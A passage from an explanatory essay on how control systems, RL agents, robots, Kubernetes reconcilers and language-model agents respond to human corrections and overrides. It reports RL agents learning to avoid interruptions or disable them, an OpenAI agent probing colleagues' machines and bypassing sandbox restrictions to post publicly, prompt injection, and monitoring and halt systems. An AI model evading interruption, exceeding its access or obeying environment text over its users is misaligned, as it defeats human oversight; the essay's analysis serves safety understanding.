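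When the correction and the disturbance are the only unknown inputs, a forecast that helps the controller cancel the disturbance also helps it identify the correction. If a forecast shows that the sun will add 1 degree and the residual is 4 degrees, the other 3 must come from a person. The controller can cancel the sun's effect in advance and move its reference by 3 degrees. An imperfect forecast helps in proportion to its accuracy. When the disturbances are random and independent at each step, a 1-bit preview halves both the remaining disturbance and the typical error in the estimated correction. If there is a third input, such as heat from an oven, the estimated correction will include it.

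The preview must also exclude human corrections. A camera that detects anything about to touch a robot arm will pick up a person's hand as readily as a swinging cable. If the controller treats every warning as a disturbance, the arm can brace before the hand arrives, and the person's push will have less effect than it would without the camera.

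## How learning controllers interpret a push or an override

A robot arm can give way when a person pushes it and still return to its old path when they let go. How long the correction lasts depends on what the controller changes in response.

The controller can suspend control, as the windows described earlier do, so that the arm stops or goes limp while someone holds it and then resumes its plan. It can move its reference to the corrected state, as a thermostat does when someone turns its dial to 24. Or it can change its objective, the rule by which it chooses references. A thermostat that did this would change its rule to favor warm evenings, and would heat the room the next day too.

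Impedance control, like suspending control, leaves the plan unchanged. If an arm carrying a mug too high above a table responds to a push by moving its reference, it bends the planned path towards the push, but the rest of the path stays high. If the arm instead changes its objective to favour low paths, it also stays low over a second table where nobody has corrected it. Losey and colleagues compared these two responses in a simulation where a robot carried coffee over a laptop. The robot that changed its objective avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The one that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

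### Learning an objective from a push

In their model, the robot's torque, u_r, and the person's, u_h, add up to move the arm, whose state is x. The person has a reward in mind for each moment of the task:

reward = θ · φ − λ|u_h|²

Here φ is a list of features, such as how close the mug is to the table, and θ is a list of weights for how much each feature matters. The last term is the cost of the person's effort. The robot can calculate the features but doesn't know θ, so it treats the person's torque as evidence. By Bayes' rule, its belief in each possible θ after a push is proportional to

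(belief before the push) × P(u_h | x, u_r, θ)

In this formula, a disturbance differs from a correction only in whether θ affects the probability of a push. If the torque is a random disturbance, θ has no effect, so the robot's belief stays the same. Losey and colleagues instead assume that people push in ways that improve the task by their own standards. A downward push is then more likely from someone who wants the mug low, so it raises the robot's belief in the weights that favour low paths.

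An exact calculation would be too slow for a moving arm, so the researchers use a shortcut. The robot first works out what path the person seems to want, by spreading the push along its planned path ξ_r:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h is the push at the moment it happened and zero at every other time. μ sets the size of the change, and A⁻¹ spreads the change smoothly over neighbouring points while the two ends stay fixed. In the version used in the experiments, a point halfway between the push and either end moves half as far as the pushed point.

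Let Φ(ξ) be the total of each feature along a path. The robot looks for the weights that make the person's paths score as far above its own as possible, with a penalty for straying from its initial weights θ₀:

θ · Σ[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − |θ − θ₀|²/(2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update after each push:

θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

Suppose the planned path scores 0.20 for closeness to the table, the bent path scores 0.35, and α is 2. The weight on closeness rises by 0.30, and the robot plans a new path with that weight. If the new path is still too high, the person pushes again and the weight rises further. Corrections accumulate in the weights much as errors accumulate in integral action, but the accumulated corrections move the robot towards what the person wants.

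The arm follows each new path with an ordinary spring-and-damper controller. The researchers chose not to start each new path from wherever the person had pushed the arm, because the arm would then never have resisted, and people could not have felt whether its planned path still led elsewhere.

Ten people tested this on a real robot arm with seven joints. None had used the robot before, and all had technical backgrounds. In the three tasks, the robot tilted a cup, carried it too high, or carried it over a laptop. The researchers showed each person the desired path and asked them to get the robot to follow it while pushing as little as possible. Everyone did each task twice with the learning controller and twice with impedance control.

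With the learning controller, people used less force and pushed for less time, and the arm's path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales where higher is better, they gave it 5.10 for needing little correction, against 1.25 for impedance control, and 4.80 for working with them, against 1.80. But they rated its responses no easier to anticipate (4.70, against 4.90 for impedance control). One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to switch the arm into another mode.

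These results are strong evidence that learning helps when every push is a correction, which was true of this study by design. The update rule does not distinguish corrections from accidental pushes, so a dragging cable that applied the same torque as the hand would produce the same update.

### Unintended learning

Someone who deliberately pushes a mug down may also tilt it by accident. If the push raises closeness to the table by 0.15 and lowers uprightness by 0.05, the update with α = 2 adds 0.30 to the weight on closeness and subtracts 0.10 from the weight on uprightness. As a result, the robot does less to avoid spilling coffee.

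Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy assumes that a person means to change only one feature at a time, so the robot updates only the feature that the push changed the most. In the example, it learns about closeness and ignores the tilt. A later push in the same task can still teach it about a different feature. In simulations of a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot towards themselves, this restriction reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

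Twelve people then compared the two rules on the real arm. In one task, only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other, both its height and its angle were. The researchers told people how each version learned but not how to teach it.

When both features were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights closer to the correct ones. When only height was wrong, the overall difference was not significant; the one-feature rule kept the angle more accurate but learned the height less well. In both tasks, it changed weights in the wrong direction less often and people said they had less to undo, but they did not spend significantly less time or force on corrections.

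The restriction therefore seems worthwhile mainly for complicated corrections. It can also backfire, because if the push in the example had lowered uprightness by 0.20, the robot would have learned only from the tilt and ignored the part of the push the person intended.

Some corrections make sense only together. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, and moving it away from the patch also brings it closer to the other arm. A robot that learns from this push alone concludes that the person wants to squeeze the bag. The alternative is to score the whole sequence under each possible objective:

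score = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_t, θ) − γ Σ|a_t|²

R is the reward of the path after correction t, K is the number of corrections so far, a_t is the size of each push, and α now makes earlier corrections count for less. The robot compares this score with the best that a person with objective θ could have achieved in K corrections. It therefore considers an objective unlikely if the pushes would have been a wasteful way to pursue it. In tests with people, this method conveyed their objectives better than learning from each push separately or only from the final path.

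All of these methods need a list of features in advance, and a robot with no feature for the angle of a chair leg cannot learn that the angle matters. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the list with a neural network, which they train to score the person's path above slightly altered versions of it. Their method learned new tasks more accurately than the earlier methods they tested, but it still assumes that whatever the person did was better than the alternatives.

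### Overrides in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes actions and receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. When a person overrides an action, what the policy learns depends on how the training data record the override.

Suppose a robot earns the most reward by driving at 2 metres per second, and a supervisor halves every speed it commands to keep it at 1. If the data record the commanded speed, the learning algorithm finds that commanding 4 earns the most reward, because the robot then drives at 2. The policy has learned to compensate for the supervisor, as it would for a worn motor. If the data record the speed the robot actually drove, 2 still looks best, so the policy keeps commanding 2 and the override still holds the robot at 1.

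Research on this problem goes back to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They asked which algorithms would learn the same behaviour as if nobody had ever interrupted them. Their answer separates two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target. Leaving out the usual discount on future rewards, the targets are

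Q-learning: r + (highest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa: r + (Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

For example, a delivery robot might choose between a corridor, which earns a reward of 6, and a route through a workshop. The workshop route leads to a gate, where going through earns 10 and turning back earns nothing. A person turns the robot back on half of its visits to the gate. The table shows the value each algorithm learns for the workshop route.

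| Algorithm | Data record that the robot turned back | Data record that it chose to go through |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 5 |
| Sarsa | 5 | 5 |
| Sarsa, using the action the policy would have chosen next | 10 | 5 |

With accurate records, Q-learning values the gate by the best action there, so the robot keeps using the workshop route and the person can keep turning it back. Sarsa averages over what happens at the gate, including the interruptions. It values the route at 5, less than the corridor's 6, so the robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa (last row) fixes this. If the data wrongly record that the robot went through, all three algorithms learn to avoid the gate.

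A Q-learning robot also has to go through the gate often enough to learn what lies beyond it. If a person turned it back every time from the start, it would have no data on what happens there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore raise the probability of interruption toward certainty only gradually.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the difference in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments. In one, a button disabled the interruptions. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it takes, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

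Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalised the problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They added one element to the standard model of reinforcement learning, a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the policy. They found that some common algorithms completely ignore changes to their actions, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that reduce their reward. A method that tries out whole policies and keeps the one with the highest total reward belongs to the second group, because it doesn't evaluate individual actions and overrides affect the total.

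With several robots, accurate records of one robot's own actions may not be enough, because one robot can learn from the interruption of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that independent learners can avoid this if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected data. This method also relies on the override being labelled.

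None of these remedies teaches the robot what the person wanted. The delivery robot returns to the gate every day, and someone has to turn it back each time. That is better than a robot that evades its supervisors, but people still have to keep repeating the correction, as they do with the arm that climbs back to its old path.

### Robots that learn to resist every push

Recording the executed action does not capture a person's push on a robot, because the motors still carry out the policy's command while the hand adds a separate force. In the training data, this force appears only as a change in the robot's state, as a gust of wind would.

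Engineers often push simulated robots at random during training so that the real ones will stay upright. The reward usually still measures how closely the robot follows its planned motion or speed. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoftMimic* that this combination rewards the robot for following the same path whatever forces act on it, so it learns to be as stiff as possible.

In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They compared a standard policy with one trained with additional pulls but the same task rewards. A third policy, CompliantBot, was trained with the same pulls but different rewards. In the motion-tracking test, they pulled on seven parts of the body in eight directions, for three seconds at a time, with a force of 5 or 10 newtons. In the walking test, they pulled sideways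 on the wrist. The table shows how far the pulled part moved.

| Test | No added pulls in training | Added pulls, same rewards | CompliantBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a motion, 5 or 10 newtons | 10.0 cm | 6.8 cm | 18.8 cm |
| Walking, 5 newtons | 13.8 cm | 9.9 cm | 17.6 cm |
| Walking, 10 newtons | 27.1 cm | 20.0 cm | 39.4 cm |

Training with added pulls made the robot yield 26% to 32% less. A test in which a spring pulled the walking robot's wrist was a partial exception. The policy trained with pulls moved slightly further than the standard one, 16.9 centimetres against 14.8, though the force on it was also higher.

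*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on a real G1, whose wrist the researchers pulled with a handheld force gauge. Moving the arm took a peak force of 24.59 newtons with a policy trained without pushes and 51.14 newtons with one trained under forces of up to 30 newtons. The body often shifted instead of the arm, and the robot could lose its balance.

This result has the same cause as the compensation for the halved speed. During training, every force moved the robot off target and reduced its reward, so the policy learned to oppose forces in general. Training never required it to learn that some forces might come from a person who wanted the robot to move.

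### Policies that learn to yield

Since the rewards cause the stiffness, recent methods change the rewards or the targets. *FACET* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) rewards a legged robot for moving like an imaginary mass held by the spring and damper of impedance control. Outside forces act on the imaginary mass too, so a robot that moves with a push now matches its target. The user chooses the stiffness. At zero, no spring pulls the robot back, and a person can lead it around on a string. In simulation, a four-legged robot trained this way withstood impulses of up to 200 newton-seconds, and adjusting the stiffness cut the impulse of a collision by 80%. *SAC-Loco* (2025) notes that this approach's success rate falls when outside forces exceed 500 newtons.

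SoftMimic calculates in advance how the robot's whole body should yield to a given force. The hand should move as if on a spring whose stiffness the user sets, while the feet stay in place and the posture stays close to the original. During training, the policy receives only the original motion but is rewarded for matching the adjusted one, so it has to infer the force from the robot's joints. A standard policy exposed to the same forces behaved like a spring of about 550 newtons per metre, while SoftMimic could follow settings from 40 to 1,000 newtons per metre. A pull of 10 newtons should therefore move the hand 25 centimetres at SoftMimic's softest setting, compared with about 2 centimetres under the standard policy.

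What the robot can sense limits that range. Its force estimate was typically off by 4 newtons, which at a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre becomes an error of 10 centimetres, the most that Margolis and colleagues would accept. Softness also increased the average joint error when nothing touched the robot, from 2.04 to 5.04 degrees when it picked up a box but only from 6.09 to 6.39 degrees when it walked.

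GentleHumanoid uses imaginary springs on the shoulders, elbows and hands, and caps the force with which the robot follows its planned motion. With the cap at 10 newtons, moving the real robot's arm took roughly 5 to 15 newtons in different postures. The force occasionally exceeded the chosen limit by 1 to 3 newtons.

In the tests above, while a force pulled on the robot, CompliantBot set the reward for following the task to zero and rewarded reducing that force instead. The task reward returned when the pull ended, and the robot learned to return to the task too. In the five seconds after release, its tracking error was on average only 0.2 millimetres larger than in a run without a pull.

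*ILA* (Cai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing policy unchanged and adds a second network that shifts the planned arm positions based on the robot's recent motion. The original policy then follows the shifted plan. This resembles admittance control, which *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes as putting the spring in the position target instead of the torque command. This approach suits learned robot policies because most output only positions.

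The researchers trained this network with one motion-tracking policy and then connected it to two others without further training. On a real G1, they pulled the wrist towards a raised position ten times for each combination. The arm never reached that position under any of the original policies, but it did every time with the network added.

| Policy | Peak pull without ILA, target never reached | Pull at the target with ILA | Joint error with no outside force, without and with ILA |
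|---|---|---|---|
| MotionTracking | 74.5 newtons | 16.9 newtons | 4.38° and 4.40° |
| MimicLite | 69.6 newtons | 10.7 newtons | 3.52° and 3.59° |
| Sonic | 77.4 newtons | 18.6 newtons | 5.36° and 5.85° |

ILA moves the reference only temporarily, so the arm returns to its original plan when the person lets go. The network learns to recognise the phases of this motion from training data in which the arm yields, holds its new position and then returns.

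### Yielding to people and to everything else

None of these policies distinguishes a person from any other source of force. GentleHumanoid's training uses the same spring formula for a person pulling the arm and an object pressing against it, changing only the position of the spring's far end. CompliantBot receives no force measurement and no label for the force's source. ILA infers the phase of an interaction but not who or what caused it. SoftMimic's tests include a wall, the corner of a table and a misplaced box, and the robot yields to all of them as it would to a hand.

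These robots yield without classifying the contact first, which is often the safer choice. Yielding becomes a problem when the robot has to resist a force to do its job. A one-kilogram object weighs about 10 newtons, so it pulls a hand with a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre down by 25 centimetres if nothing compensates for the weight. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand sinks by 1 centimetre. Margolis and colleagues expect that robots will need to change their stiffness during a task, using more to lift a heavy box and less to hand something to a person. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) studies a four-legged robot that has to yield while carrying a load. Failures were most common when the forces were strong and the loads were light.

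These policies also do not change their objectives after a push. They make a correction easier to apply, but most of them undo it when the push ends. A person who wants a humanoid to carry a mug lower can now guide its hand with 10 or 20 newtons instead of 70, but has to do so on every trip.

A robot could combine the two approaches by yielding to every force but learning only from those that a contact classifier identifies as deliberate. Learning should require stronger evidence than yielding, because the error from wrongly yielding to a bump usually ends with the contact, while a wrong lesson stays in the objective until someone notices and corrects it. Suppose a robot receives 20 accidental bumps for every deliberate correction, and its classifier mistakes 10% of the bumps for corrections. Even if it recognised every correction, it would learn from two accidents for each one.

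## Replanning software and language-model agents

Unlike a robot arm, a program can record which account changed a setting and when. Many software control loops do not use that record, and they remove any difference between a system's state and a stored description, whoever caused it.

### An emergency edit, step by step

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a group of computers, or cluster. Its controllers are small programs that each move the cluster's current state towards a desired one, which engineers call reconciliation. *Controllers*, a page of the official documentation, introduces them by comparison with a thermostat.

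Argo CD is a reconciler that takes its desired state from Git, a system that records every version of a set of files and who made each change. People edit the files, and Argo CD makes the cluster match them.

Suppose the files ask for three copies of an online shop's server. Traffic surges one night, and the engineer on call types a command that raises the number to ten in the cluster itself. If Argo CD's self-healing is on, the following happens:

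1. The live setting changes from 3 to 10. A Kubernetes controller takes the new number as its reference and starts seven more copies.
2. The edit triggers a new comparison, because Argo CD refreshes an application whenever one of its resources changes, as Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization* explains.
3. Argo CD finds 10 in the cluster and 3 in Git, and marks the application "OutOfSync".
4. Normally it would stop there, because it applies each version of the files only once. Self-healing lifts that limit. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, it applies the files again after a timeout, which is 5 seconds by default.
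5. The live setting returns to 3, and the Kubernetes controller shuts down seven copies.

The Kubernetes controller treated the edit as a new reference and started the extra copies, but Argo CD treated it as a disturbance and reverted it. If the shop's server takes half a minute to start, the extra copies were removed before they could serve any customers.

The OutOfSync status does not show why the two states differ. Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* lists several causes that don't involve an engineer, such as a mistake in the files, another controller that rewrites a setting, or a template that generates a new random value each time Argo CD reads it. A rule that acts only on the status must treat them all like the emergency edit.

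The engineer could have changed the number in Git instead. But Argo CD checks Git for new versions only every two to three minutes by default, so an engineer in a hurry has a good reason to edit the cluster directly, which is faster but doesn't last.

Self-healing is off by default. With it off, the ten copies stay until the files next change. That change triggers a sync, which restores every declared setting, so the shop could drop back to three days later because a colleague changed an unrelated line. Argo CD warns about a similar case, in which an application draws on several sources and a change in one of them undoes a live edit to a part that another source describes.

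Argo CD also has some protection against mistakes in the reference. It doesn't delete resources that have disappeared from Git unless someone turns on the pruning setting. Even then, it won't apply files that would leave the application with no resources unless someone has allowed that too. This second check is a size threshold on the human channel, and it is useful because an empty target is much more likely to be an accident than a request.

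### Making the edit last

Editing the files in Git changes the reference, as turning the thermostat's dial does. Argo CD encourages this by blocking application rollbacks while automated sync is on. A rollback would change the cluster but leave the newer version in Git, so the loop could undo it. Openly blocking the command is better than letting it have no effect, as happened when the pilots at Nagoya used their trim switch.

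The engineer can also pause the loop by switching off automated sync or adding a label that stops all processing of the application. The label is an experimental feature, and Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile* notes that the application's status is not updated while the label is in place. The pause therefore protects the deliberate change but also hides accidental ones, and it lasts until somebody remembers to end it.

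Pausing a loop means editing its settings, and another loop may control those settings. Some teams use an ApplicationSet, which generates many applications from one template. Switching off automated sync in the settings of one of these applications has no effect, so the engineer has to switch it off in the ApplicationSet.

A third remedy is to record who is responsible for each setting. Kubernetes can do this through a feature that Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes. Each object carries a list of its fields, with the name of the "manager" that last set each one, the type of operation and the time. If a program then tries to apply a different value to a field that someone else manages, Kubernetes rejects the request and reports a conflict. The program has three ways to respond:

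- It can force its own value through and become the only manager.
- It can drop the field from its request, leaving the live value alone and giving up its claim.
- It can copy the live value into its own desired state and share the field.

As a feedback loop, the program can reject the edit, stop controlling the edited quantity, or change its reference to match the edit. The warning comes before the program has cancelled anything, whereas the robot arm's detector could not warn that early.

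In practice the protection is weaker. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they manage, because the controllers may be unable to resolve those conflicts. This makes sense for a program that must repair faults unattended, but it means that the automatic loops most likely to undo a person's edit also skip the warning. The standard command-line tool also records its apply requests under the name "kubectl", so an engineer and a faulty script that both use it leave the same name. A team that wants to tell them apart has to choose distinct names in advance.

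The most reliable arrangement is often to leave the number of copies out of the declared state. Teams do this when they let an autoscaler, a controller that adds copies as the load rises, set the number. If an engineer deletes the number from the files before the autoscaler has claimed the field, Kubernetes resets it to the default of 1, which could take down a busy shop. To avoid this, the engineer can wait to delete the number until the autoscaler writes its own and causes a conflict, or apply the old number under a temporary manager's name until then.

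| Remedy | What happens to the ten copies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number in Git | They stay | Up to about three minutes before they start |
| Switch off self-healing | They stay until the files next change | Accidental changes stay too |
| Stop all reconciliation | They stay until someone restarts it | Nobody sees new differences |
| Record who owns the field | The reconciler gets a conflict, unless it forces its value | Someone has to choose informative names |
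| Leave the number out of Git | They stay | Nothing reverts a mistaken number |

### What reaches a language model as an instruction

A language-model agent consists of a model and a program around it, called the harness. The harness sends the model a text containing instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier steps. The model replies with a next step, such as running a command or editing a file, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. Role labels mark each part of the text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. The developer and the user are supposed to give the instructions, while tool results describe the environment.

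A person can try to correct an agent in the middle of a task by sending it a message, changing a file it is working on, or stopping a tool it is running, but only the message is certain to arrive as an instruction.

| What the person does | What the model receives | What else could produce the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a message | Text with the user's label | Nothing, if only the user can write there |
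| Changes a file | Nothing until the agent reads the file again, then a tool result | A formatting program, another agent, a save that failed |
| Stops a tool | An error or a cut-off result | A crash, a time limit |

Suppose a user deletes a function by hand because it is wrong, but the agent's plan still includes it. At its next check, the agent finds the function missing and writes it again, as in the example of the engineer's ten servers. Similarly, if the harness gives the same error message when a person stops the agent and when a time limit expires, an agent that retries after a timeout will also retry after a person stops it. By the indistinguishability result, a more capable model given the same text could not tell the two apart either.

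OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem with a model built to work for very long periods. While OpenAI staff were trying out the model, a computing resource it had been using disappeared. The model began exploring other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged the incident low in severity and saw no good reason for the behaviour. The account does not explain why the resource disappeared. The model may have been unable to tell whether someone had deliberately removed the machine or it had crashed.

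Such mistakes matter more when an agent is persistent. Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. A restriction is a kind of standing correction, put there by someone to keep the agent from doing something. A loop that keeps acting on any remaining error will eventually get past a constant obstacle if there is a way around it, much as integral action cancels a constant disturbance.

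If the harness keeps a copy of each file as the agent last left it, any later difference must come from outside the agent. This difference is again the residual, and here it is exact, because the harness can compare files character by character, with no sensor noise and no model of friction. The residual still doesn't identify the source of the change. The file's recorded owner may not help either, since a coding agent often runs under its user's own account. But a text editor can report that the user typed a change, and a harness that runs the formatting program itself can recognise that program's changes.

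The harness can then add a notice that the user changed certain lines. Like the meter on the fan heater's plug, the notice gives the source and size of the correction, but not its purpose. The user may have deleted the function for good or may be about to paste it into another file, and the agent's next step should depend on which. Unlike a thermostat, the agent can ask. One question takes the user a few seconds, but if the agent asked about every change over several days, the user would soon stop reading the questions.

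### Tests of corrections in the middle of a task

*When Users Change Their Mind* tests how well web-browsing agents use corrections sent as messages, the channel that ought to work. The researchers took 165 tasks on imitation websites, such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. They split each request into an incomplete or mistaken first version and a later message from the user that put it right. They checked by hand that each message was necessary for solving the task.

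To time the interruption, the researchers first let the agent finish the task with only the initial request, then replayed 60% of its actions and inserted the message. The table gives results for messages that added a requirement, calculated from the study's counts of paired runs.

| Model | Solved without the message | Solved with the message | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 (55%) | 1 |
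| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 (44%) | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 (38%) | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 (30%) | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 (27%) | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 (22%) | 5 |

The agents clearly took in the messages, which rarely did harm. Most of the gain came within about ten actions of the message. When the message corrected a mistake in the request, most agents that never received it solved almost none of the tasks, while Opus solved more than half of the tasks within about 15 actions. When the message withdrew a detail, agents often succeeded without the message, and it mainly helped them finish sooner.

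The failures are harder to interpret because the comparison runs never received the missing information. They don't show how many tasks each model would have solved with the full request from the start, and some of the 74 tasks that Opus failed may have been too hard for it regardless. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do.

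Interruptions hardly changed the average number of actions, with Opus taking one fewer after the message and Sonnet 0.8 more. The models wrote more, from about 38 extra tokens (pieces of words) for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku, and the largest increases usually came in tasks that failed with or without the message. In the four tasks where Sonnet succeeded without the message but failed with it, Sonnet took about 22 extra actions before failing. The corrections were mild because none invalidated work the agent had already done, as a correction would if the agent had been editing the wrong database.

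Voice agents must also distinguish corrections from murmurs of agreement, because both arrive through the microphone. *IHBench* (2026) tests what such an agent does after an interruption. In its example, an agent is explaining which documents an insurance claim needs when the customer interrupts to say that the address was a work address. The agent has to stop talking, recognise the remark as a correction, record the new address, avoid repeating what the customer has already heard, and continue from the right step. It could detect the interruption perfectly and still fail to record the correction. If the customer had only said "mm-hm", there would be nothing to record.

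Measurements of this kind depend heavily on who does the scoring. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) studies agents that keep reasoning while they speak and while interruptions arrive, and compares each model with a version of itself whose reasoning the researchers suppressed. One judge scored every model higher with continuous reasoning, while another, reading the same transcripts, scored every model lower. The paper's main measure is instead a checklist of tasks the agent had to complete, which the researchers fixed before scoring and applied only to what the agent said aloud. That seems the right approach for corrections too, since whether the address in the claim has changed is a question of fact.

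An agent can also register a correction but later stop following it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Web tasks that end after about 30 steps provide little evidence of whether an agent will still follow a correction many hours later.

### When the surroundings give the orders

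An agent that obeys any text it reads may mistake a sentence worded like a command in a web page, an email or a file comment for a correction from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the sentence on purpose.

Text can mislead an agent without anyone intending it. OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack. Under the contest's rules, however, entrants submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead, bypassing its sandbox's restrictions to do so. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, which found the submission during an outside evaluation.

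The contest's rules were genuine and relevant, and the model needed to read them. Its mistake was ranking them above an instruction from the people it worked for. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool result. This is separation by channel, with the role label identifying the channel.

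This separation is weaker than the one a thermostat's dial provides, because an agent's labels and the content they mark arrive in one stream of text, and the same network processes both. Training makes the model likely to follow the labels but does not guarantee it. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a model wrongly obeys 1 in 100 commands in its environment, and each failure is independent, an agent that encounters 100 of them has a 63% chance of obeying at least one.

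Making the model more suspicious of tool results reduces this error but causes another, in which the model ignores text the user wants it to follow. A user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide, which is also text from the environment. Similarly, a user who says "Do whatever the ticket says" has authorized the agent to follow the ticket's instructions. To decide how much weight to give a text, an agent therefore needs to know what the user has delegated as well as where the text came from.

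Some designs do not let the model that reads untrusted text decide what the agent does. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. Another reads the web pages and emails but can only fill in blanks in that plan, such as a date or a price, and an ordinary program checks each value before using it. A command hidden in an email therefore cannot add or change steps, although a false price can still enter the plan. This restriction also makes the agent less flexible. If an email says that the meeting has moved to another city, the agent cannot add a train booking to the plan unless the user approves it.

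The same caution applies to notices about user edits. If the harness delivers the notice as ordinary text inside a tool result, anyone who can write to a file can imitate it, and the agent again cannot tell a human correction from an environmental disturbance. The notice helps only if it arrives through a channel that text from files and web pages cannot enter.

### A halt outside the model's loop

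A message telling an agent to stop is an input that the agent has to read, recognise and obey. A halt can instead act on the systems that run the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and relies on containment during research. A system called Control Room tracks every research job that runs a model and, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

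凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. A monitoring model examines the working model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. An agent needs new output from its model for every step, so the job soon makes another request. The software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. The 35-second delay occurs because stored copies of earlier permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

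This chain doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on the researcher remembering to include a stop function in the job. If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses requests from all the jobs it covers. This causes some needless stops, as does the off-switch that treats a falling rock as a person, but in research they usually do little harm.

The halt may be the fastest part of the process. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent in training reached a chatbot outside its isolated network. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job 2.5 hours after that. Control Room can shorten only the part of those 2.5 hours spent carrying out the decision to stop.

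A deadline can shorten the remaining delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that time. Under that standard, a job like the one in September would stop roughly two hours sooner than it did. The default matters more than how quickly a job can be switched off, because the job now ends unless someone decides to continue it. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

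OpenAI built a gentler version for its long-running model. A monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable on its own even when the sequence doesn't. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It rated all the missed actions as low in severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

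A halt sets the controller to zero. L is then zero and S is 1, so the loop no longer opposes corrections or rejects disturbances. That is fine if the system is safe when nothing controls it. But an agent halted halfway through moving a company's records between two databases may leave both unusable. And because the halt blocks only new output from the model, a program the agent already started may keep running.

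A large group of agents can do a lot in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each agent made a request every 5 seconds, the group could make 70,000 more requests in that time.

A halt also carries no explanation. If the job resumes with the same text, nothing in the model's input favors a different plan, so whoever stopped it still has to send the correction as an instruction. And if training scores a halted run as a failure, the model may learn to avoid halts, as the delivery robot learned to avoid the gate under Sarsa.

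### Which parts of the theory apply

Bode's integral can apply to a reconciler when it controls a number. Suppose a configuration in Git specifies three servers. A script alternately adds two and removes two, and the reconciler restores the number to three after each command. The table shows the number of servers just after each command.

| Command | Without the reconciler | With the reconciler |
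|---|---|---|
| Add two | 5 | 5 |
| Remove two | 3 | 1 |
| Add two | 5 | 5 |
| Remove two | 3 | 1 |

The script's author wanted to switch between three and five servers, but each time the script removed two, the reconciler had already removed the extra two, so the swing doubled from two servers to four. This reconciler has the same sensitivity function, S = (z − 1)/z, as a thermostat that adds the whole error at each step, and it obeys Bode's rule.

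The rule doesn't apply when the script sets the number of servers directly, with "make it five" and "make it three". The number then goes 5, 3, 5, 3 with or without the reconciler. How much each command changes the number depends on the current number, so the effects of two commands no longer add and the system is not linear.

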